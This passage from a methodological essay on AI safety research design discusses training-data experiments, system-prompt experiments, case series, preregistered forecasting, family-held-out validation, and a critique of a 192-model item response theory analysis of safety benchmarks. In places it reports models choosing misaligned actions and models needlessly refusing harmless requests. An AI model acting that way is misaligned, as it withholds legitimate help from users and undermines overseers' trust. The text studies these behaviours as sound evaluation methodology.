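| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Each condition has only one training run, which took about 20,000 hours of H100 chip time. The error bars come from eight ways of formatting the questions, so they do not show how much the result would change if the team trained the same model again. That change can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that results from repeated training runs varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 150 small models failed to refuse, and attributed 49% of the variance to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed.

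Some of the effects in the table could be due to chance, and a rough estimate of the noise helps identify which. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, and in the most extreme case a harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A range of 9 points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or 5.7 points. This estimate is only approximate here because it comes from a different test and a different stage of training. Still, the drop from 45% to 9% with well-behaved examples is more than six times as large and looks too big to be chance, while the rise from 45% to 51% with badly behaved examples is about the size of the noise. The badly behaved examples also showed no effect on the textbook questions.

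The causal claim holds for this architecture, data and model size, but another developer might get a different result. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. Afterwards, the model trained on badly behaved examples chose misaligned actions less often than the baseline did. The benefit of the well-behaved examples persisted. When a system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. A developer with a different post-training recipe would have to test both effects again.

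### Experiments within each model

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model, but they can change its instructions and measure the shift:

shiftᵢ = score of model i with the change − score of model i without it

Anything fixed about the model, including its developer, size and release date, is the same in both terms, so none of the common causes from the previous section can explain the shift. Researchers can collect more observations by running new conversations, which lets them test each model separately. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) reports 24 such tests, covering three preregistered hypotheses in four models and two languages, each with its own effect size and interval.

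Lopez-Sola and colleagues tried several system prompts and counted safe responses to 300 harmful requests. Two prompts raised the count sharply. One was a 171-word contemplative text about mindfulness and care, and the other told the model it was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. They also tested 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The tax-evader prompt made models refuse many more of these, while the contemplative prompt had little effect. Both prompts therefore made models safer, but the contemplative prompt left them more useful, because the tax-evader prompt mostly made them refuse.

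The choice of control condition matters just as much. Lopez-Sola and colleagues let two copies of a model talk freely for 60 messages and then gave it the harmful requests. Safe responses increased in every model that had room to improve, and most of all after conversations that reached "spiritual bliss", a state of gratitude and abstract meditative language. But those conversations came mainly from the Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models, and the others mainly from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3, so this was again a comparison between models. In DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also reduced harmful answers. The team therefore suggests that much of the effect may come from extended conversation and little from its spiritual content.

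A within-model experiment can show that a particular change affects a particular model. A claim about contemplative prompts in general would need several such prompts, since a single prompt may work because of one phrase. The average shift over eight models describes those eight, and treating it as an estimate for all models would bring back the sampling problem.

### Case series

Doctors who see a few patients with a rare condition often publish a case series, which describes each patient without estimating how common anything is. Much of Lopez-Sola and colleagues' reporting on their eight models resembles a case series, although they call the models a "population". The team emphasises three kinds of result because the models are not independent draws.

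- **Unanimity counts** give the number of positions on which all the models agree. On 53 of the 119 positions in a survey of worldviews, either every model endorsed the position in all ten administrations or no model ever did.
- **Paired shifts** compare each model's answers before and after a change of prompt or a conversation.
- **Sign agreement** records whether the models moved in the same direction.

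The 53 unanimous positions represent fewer than 53 separate agreements, because the 119 positions are answer options to 42 questions, some of which allow only one choice. If every model always picks the same one of three options on such a question, all three count as unanimous, since the models also agree in rejecting the other two.

Finding a trait in every model of a series is also weak evidence about models outside it. Even if eight independent models all had the trait, the share of the population with it could plausibly be as low as 69%, because 0.69⁸ is about 0.05. If the models were so similar that they provided only as much information as four independent ones, the share could be as low as 47%.

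A small series is better at refuting general claims. Anthropic first reported the spiritual bliss state in its own Claude models, so it was unclear whether other models reached it too. In the conversation experiment, four of the seven models reached it, including models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and three mostly did not. This refutes both the claim that only Claude does this and the claim that all language models do, however the models are related.

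Readers also need to know which models are missing from each result. Lopez-Sola and colleagues provide a table of the conditions each model completed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined the tax-evader prompt on one survey, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined both questionnaires, and Qwen3 235B was no longer available for the harmless requests. If models that refuse a questionnaire differ from those that answer it, leaving them out without saying so would make the series look more uniform than it is.

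The paper departs from this approach in an exploratory analysis, where a shift towards moral relativism correlated at 0.66 with the change in safe responses. Each data point was one model with one prompt, so the same model appears several times, which is pseudoreplication.

### Prediction on later releases

A relation between capability and safety may be useful for forecasting even if nobody can say what population the original models represent. To test this, a researcher writes down the relation, waits for new models, and measures how far the predictions miss. For the eight invented models K1 to N2, the fitted line was safety = 30 + 0.5 × capability. Before the new models appear, the researcher would fix those coefficients, an error measure such as the average absolute error, and a baseline to beat, such as predicting the old average safety score of 62.5 for every new model. Without a baseline,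 a small error might only mean that the new models all score about the same.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, developed a protocol for committing to an analysis in this way. It is meant to keep researchers who label data with models from adjusting the prompt until they get the result they want. They built two labelling tasks with no real effect and registered the procedure on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model released afterwards was Grok 4.20, on 31 March. Of the seven combinations of task and prompt settings that had produced a false effect with the previous model, six did not produce one with Grok 4.20.

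Much of their template would suit a safety study. Researchers use it to state the eligible model families, the rule for choosing among new releases, the formula for the outcome, the exclusions, and what to do if a new family appears. The rule should be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a given release qualifies. A correlation needs more than one new model. The 20 models in their study came out over 293 days, or roughly one every 15 days. At that rate, collecting ten later models would take about five months, and they would still come from at most four developers.

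It helps to predict a range as well as a direction. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) set numerical bounds before scoring any predictions on its test data, and nine of thirteen outcomes matched what it had specified. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) made four predictions about models added after the main analysis; two held and two failed. It kept the new models out of the pooled statistics, so the failures remained visible.

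The best worked example of a test ordered by date uses general benchmark scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier and a few known scores for each new model. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the calculation counts each known score as an error of zero. If ten of a model's 30 scores are known, the overall median is roughly the lower quartile of the errors on the other 20. A safety study with this design should compute the error on the unknown scores alone.

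### Siblings on both sides of a test

Waiting for new models is slow, so researchers often hold back a random subset of existing models, fit the relation to the rest, and test it on the subset. This test is weaker if the fitting set includes another model from a held-out model's family (a sibling). The eight invented models illustrate the problem because they come in four families of two. The table compares the fitted line with a method that also adds the sibling's distance from that line to each prediction.

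| Held out each time | Average error, line only | Average error, line plus sibling's deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One model, with its sibling in the fit | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| A whole family | 8.4 | 8.4, since no sibling is available |

An analyst who held out one model at a time would report an error of 2.3 points and conclude that the second method works very well, but it does no better than the line for a model from a new developer. Flexible prediction methods can have the same problem even if they weren't designed to use a model's siblings, because they can still pick up family resemblance.

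Biologists have the same problem with related molecules. *Refnd* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts how strongly peptides (short chains of amino acids) act against microbes. Its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.664 under a random split, but at only 0.575 under a split that separated similar peptides. For language models, *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) reports that on most collections of benchmark scores, models from a left-out family were harder to predict than models held out in ordinary cross-validation.

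The remedy is to put every model from a given family or developer in the test set. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) does this for five families of about 19 to 59 models, and *ModelLens* (2026) does it for a group of recent families. Testing on later models does not replace this step, because the data used for the fit usually include a new release's predecessors from the same developer, as must have been true for many of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's targets. The most demanding test uses later models from developers left out of the fit, because both the period and the developer are then new.

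### Which parts of a finding carry over

"Does this generalise?" is too broad a question, since one part of a finding may carry over when another does not. Trott defines a model by its architecture, its initial parameters and its training data, any of which may limit a finding. For the internal components of models, he proposes five ways in which a finding might carry over:

- **Functional:** components in both models do the same job.
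- **Developmental:** they emerge at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they occupy similar places in the network.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in similar ways.
- **Configurational:** they correspond to similar regions or structures among the model's weights.

In his own experiment, described earlier, the time at which certain attention heads form was much more consistent across models than their location. A single curve based on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest previous-token attention across all 36 Pythia runs. But the heads appeared earlier and became stronger in larger models, so even the finding about timing held only approximately from one model to another. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) applies the same approach to heads that help resolve ambiguous words, and checks results from a single Pythia-14M model against nine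 seeds.

Trott's axes are for mechanisms, but a safety researcher can break down a behavioural finding in a similar way. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the effect of the well-behaved examples carried over to new questions and survived post-training, while the effect of the badly behaved examples did neither. Nobody has yet tested whether either effect carries over to much larger models or to another developer's data. Reporting these results separately is more useful than saying that the findings "may not generalise", because the next team can see what to vary.

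### From the wording of a claim to a design

| Wording of the claim | Design it needs | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| "Adding this data makes models safer" | Controlled set of models | Several training runs per condition |
| "This prompt makes model M safer" | Within-model experiment | A control prompt, and a check for excessive refusal |
| "Some models do this", or "not all models do" | Case series | A list of models and conditions, including refusals |
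| "This relation will hold for next year's models" | Prediction on later releases | A formula, error measure and baseline fixed in advance |
| "This relation holds for other developers" | Test on left-out developers | No siblings in the fit |
| "More capable models tend to be safer" | Cross-model correlation | A named target population and an interval that allows for dependence |

Claims with verbs such as "makes" and "improves" need an experiment, claims with "will" need a test on new models, and claims with "tend to" need a sample. Some claims need two designs. For example, "This prompt makes language models safer" is a causal claim that also covers untested models. To test it, a team could run a within-model experiment on current models, register the prompt, the control and the expected shift, and then repeat the experiment on the next eligible releases from developers outside the original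 study.

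## Appraising a safety study of 192 models

In August 2026, Rivera, Shah and colleagues published *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which they call the largest psychometric analysis of language model safety tests so far. They put 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks to 192 chat models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one interface. The 2024 safetywashing study had 26 chat models, so this one shows how far a much larger sample avoids the problems described in earlier sections.

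### From answers to abilities

An ordinary benchmark score gives every question the same weight. Item response theory, which testers developed for human exams, estimates each test taker's ability together with the properties of each question. The two-parameter version is

P(model i passes question j) = 1 / (1 + exp[−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)])

where θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. On a question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, a model with ability −1 passes 12% of the time and a model with ability 1 passes 88% of the time. If the discrimination is only 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, and a pass reveals much less about the model. "Ability" here is just a tendency to give the answers that a benchmark counts as correct, such as refusals.

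Rivera and colleagues fitted this formula to each benchmark separately, so each model had up to eight ability estimates. Of the 192 models, 169 had results on all eight benchmarks, and 134 were included in the factor analysis, which therefore used a table of 134 rows and eight columns.

A single factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. The team called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward models for refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that they might wrongly refuse. The paper's averages for these three tests imply that the two negative correlations average about −0.72. Refusal strictness correlated with contextual harm at 0.65 but was practically unrelated to truthfulness (0.01).

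Exams for people usually have many test takers and few questions, but the reverse is true here. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on real benchmarks. They found that the estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there are few models or when the models' abilities are not normally distributed, as can happen when models cluster. Rivera and colleagues had a related problem. Their fitting procedure initially hit its iteration limit on most benchmarks, so they added assumptions about plausible parameter values.

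This is probably a bigger problem for the question parameters than for the correlations between benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula on six safety benchmarks. On each one, the estimated abilities ranked the models in almost the same order as the plain scores did (Spearman correlations of 0.97 or more). An analyst who used the share of safe answers instead would probably have found similar factors.

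### What a hosting catalogue covers

OpenRouter's catalogue lists models that somebody thought worth hosting at the time. Unlike the Open LLM Leaderboard, it includes closed models and leaves out thousands of uploads that hardly anyone uses. It also leaves out models that hosts have withdrawn or that companies keep for themselves. Its natural target population is the models that a developer could rent in mid-2026, which suits somebody choosing a model to build on. Each model counts equally, so a niche role-playing model has the same weight as GPT-4o.

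The roster is a poor match for claims about frontier models. It includes only the mini and nano versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 generation, and its most recent Claude Opus model, Opus 4, lacks complete results. It also includes Llama Guard 4, which Meta built to label messages as safe or unsafe, not to hold conversations. Rivera and colleagues found two catalogue entries that seem to run on the same weights, so entries are not always separate models.

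The appendix lists models from 36 developers. Alibaba has 36 Qwen models, Mistral 19, OpenAI 17, Google 16 and Z.ai 12, so five companies supply 100 of the 192 models. Eleven developers have one model each. Grouping models by developer also separates some related ones. Five models from Nous Research, NVIDIA and DeepSeek have "Llama" in their names, in addition to Meta's own eleven models. OpenAI's 17 models range from GPT-3.5 to recent open models, and few analysts would call them one family.

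This mix changed when 58 models were dropped before the factor analysis. The roster marks the first 23 dropped, which lacked results on at least one benchmark.

| | All 192 models | 169 with complete results |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 36 | 32 |
| Qwen models | 36 (19%) | 36 (21%) |
| OpenAI models | 17 (9%) | 15 (9%) |
| Anthropic models | 6 (3%) | 3 (2%) |

None of the 23 is a Qwen model. If the gaps were random, the chance of that would be below 1%. Half of the Anthropic models dropped out, as did every model from four small developers. The roster does not mark the other 35 models, so a reader would have to identify them from the published data. If none of those were Qwen models either, Qwen would make up 27% of the factor analysis.

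Whether this matters depends on how the missing models behave. If they were mostly strict refusers, for example, losing them would narrow the range of refusal strictness and weaken its correlations. A reader can easily check this for any pair of benchmarks by comparing the correlation among all models with results on both to the correlation among the 134.

### Intervals that allow for shared developers

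In the group of 169, the average model has about 14 siblings (other models from the same developer). If the 134 have a similar mix of developers, the average falls to about 11. The table shows how this affects three of the published correlations. It uses Fisher's interval and the design effect for a slope, with two guesses at the intraclass correlation of both measures. AdvBench tests refusal of harmful instructions, Health-ORSC-Bench tests the handling of health questions, and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) tests whether safe behaviour persists when the writing style changes.

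| Benchmarks | Correlation | 134 independent models | Intraclass correlation 0.3 (about 68 effective models) | Intraclass correlation 0.5 (about 36 effective models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 0.85 to 0.92 | 0.83 to 0.93 | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC-Bench | 0.58 | 0.46 to 0.68 | 0.40 to 0.72 | 0.31 to 0.76 |
| AHB and TruthfulQA | −0.56 | −0.67 to −0.43 | −0.70 to −0.37 | −0.75 to −0.28 |

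A large sample does help. Even under the more pessimistic guess, all three correlations keep their signs and the first is clearly strong. The intraclass correlations are invented, but anyone with the published scores could estimate them.

### Counting factors when models are related

Rivera and colleagues used several criteria to choose the number of factors, which gave different results. The comparative fit index first passed its usual threshold of 0.95 at three factors. The root mean square error of approximation never reached the level that counts as a close fit. One version of parallel analysis gave three factors, and another, based on principal components, gave two. The team also fitted models with one to four dimensions directly to the answers on 5,055 questions. The Bayesian information criterion was best at two dimensions. Log-likelihood on held-out models rose by 14,718 with the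 second dimension, 6,794 with the third and 2,286 with the fourth.

The study concludes that there are at least two abilities and that its data cannot settle whether there is a third. It also notes that its sample is large for research on language models but small by the standards of human testing. It states both limits fairly, but the evidence is weaker than a count of 134 suggests because some models share a developer.

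Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues of the real data's correlation matrix with those from random data of the same size. Each eigenvalue measures how much variance one component captures. A factor counts if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the eigenvalues at the same rank in the random data. The rows of the random data are independent, so the comparison treats the 134 models as independent too. Among 134 independent models, chance correlations between unrelated benchmarks have a standard deviation of about 0.09. With an effective sample of 36, it would be about 0.17. The threshold is therefore too low, and similarity within model families can be enough to make an extra factor exceed it. The random data also contain no factors, but a fair test of a third factor would use comparison data that contain two.

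One large developer can create a factor. Suppose two tests are uncorrelated among that developer's models and among everyone else's. The developer supplies a fifth of the sample, and its models score two standard deviations higher on both tests. Across the whole sample, the tests would correlate at about 0.39, and a factor analysis would treat the developer's effect on scores as a trait that the tests share. The contextual harm factor is the most vulnerable to this because it rests mainly on a single correlation, the 0.58 between AdvBench and Health-ORSC-Bench. An analyst could recompute the factors without the Qwen models to see whether it still appears.

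The BIC is also sensitive to dependence among the models. The published values use a sample size of 134. As a crude check, the models can be counted as 68, both in the penalty and by scaling down the log-likelihood, and the best BIC is then at one dimension instead of two. The case for a second ability is still good, but it rests more on the correlations than on the BIC. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that models should decline, correlate at 0.52, while the truthfulness factor is nearly unrelated to refusal strictness, and one dimension could hardly produce both results.

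Researchers who study pupils within schools also face this problem. *Problems with Ignoring Clustering in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, a simulation study, fitted ordinary factor models to clustered data. Loadings measure how strongly each test reflects a factor, and their standard errors were substantially biased when reliability differed between the individual and group levels, particularly with large clusters. The 36 Qwen models form a large cluster for a sample of 192.

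Reporting the share of resamples that support each number of factors would be more informative than reporting only "three factors". *Improving the Use of Parallel Analysis by Accounting for Sampling Variability* proposes this for small samples. For AI models, the analyst should resample whole developers instead of single models. If 90% of the resamples gave at least two factors but only half gave three, readers could see that the claim of at least two factors is better supported than the claim of three.

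Even a stable factor still has to be interpreted, and Rivera and colleagues caution that their factor names summarise the pattern of loadings and do not refer to validated traits. The truthfulness factor could partly reflect general capability, since scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA correlated closely with capability in the safetywashing study. Correlating each factor with a capabilities score would help to settle this.

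### One ability per benchmark

The factor analysis also assumes that each benchmark measures a single ability. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for HarmBench, using 81 models from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard. They sorted the benchmark's questions into direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Estimating a separate ability for each type predicted held-out answers better than estimating one overall ability, with a log-loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.258 against 0.322. Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but ability on copyright requests correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorised.

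Most of this objection probably does not apply to the 192-model study. An appendix describes its HarmBench pool as 196 direct requests, so copyright and contextual questions could not have affected the result. But this also means the correlation of 0.89 with SORRY-Bench applies only to that part of HarmBench.

Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of the same estimated ability, and found that the two groups passed 13 of 398 questions at different rates. Only one difference remained when they matched models separately on each type of question. They describe their models as a convenience sample clustered by developer, "not independent examinees", and limit their results to that pool. The same comparison on the larger roster could show which questions Qwen models pass at different rates from other models of the same estimated ability.

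### Short tests and siblings

Rivera and colleagues also built a fixed 25-question test for each factor and checked it on models left out of the fitting, averaging the results over 20 splits of the sample.

| Ability | Rank correlation with full result, chosen questions | Rank correlation with full result, random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 |
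| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Random splits can separate siblings. All but eight of the 169 models have at least one sibling in the sample, so nearly every held-out model would have had relatives among the models used to choose the questions. Siblings can inflate only the advantage of chosen questions over random ones, because picking questions at random uses no information about other models. For contextual harm, that advantage is 0.02. Spagliardi and colleagues report similar savings, but they also held out ten models at random each time, so the agreement between the studies does not rule out the problem. A test that held out all of a developer's models together would rule it out.

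Intervals across the 20 splits do not address this either, because every split reuses the same models. In a forum post, also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the team adds that the question parameters are specific to its models and that future models will need their own calibration.

### Conclusions about this cohort and beyond it

The most useful finding is that HarmBench's direct requests and SORRY-Bench rank these models in much the same way, so averaging the two counts nearly the same behaviour twice. Someone comparing models from this roster could drop one of the two tests and lose little. That decision concerns only the models in the study, so it needs neither a confidence interval nor a claim about a wider population.

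The warning about averages is just as well supported. When Rivera and colleagues averaged unadjusted scores from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, OR-Bench-Hard partly cancelled the other two, and 25 adaptively chosen questions recovered the resulting ranking at 0.79. After they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that a higher score on any test meant more refusal, the figure was 0.96. However, the reversed average measures strictness rather than safety, because models score higher for refusing harmless requests.

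Because the sample is large, the claim that safety benchmarks measure at least two abilities probably holds for other models available for rent. A third ability is much less certain, even among those models. The sample doesn't support extending either claim to the strongest closed models, whose developers may train refusals differently.

The negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard shows only that the stricter models in this sample also tended to refuse more harmless requests. It does not establish that training a model to refuse more harmful requests must cause more needless refusals. Some developers may have found ways to improve on both measures, and a correlation across 134 models could hide those exceptions. To find out whether the trade-off is avoidable, a team would need a controlled set of models trained on different refusal data.
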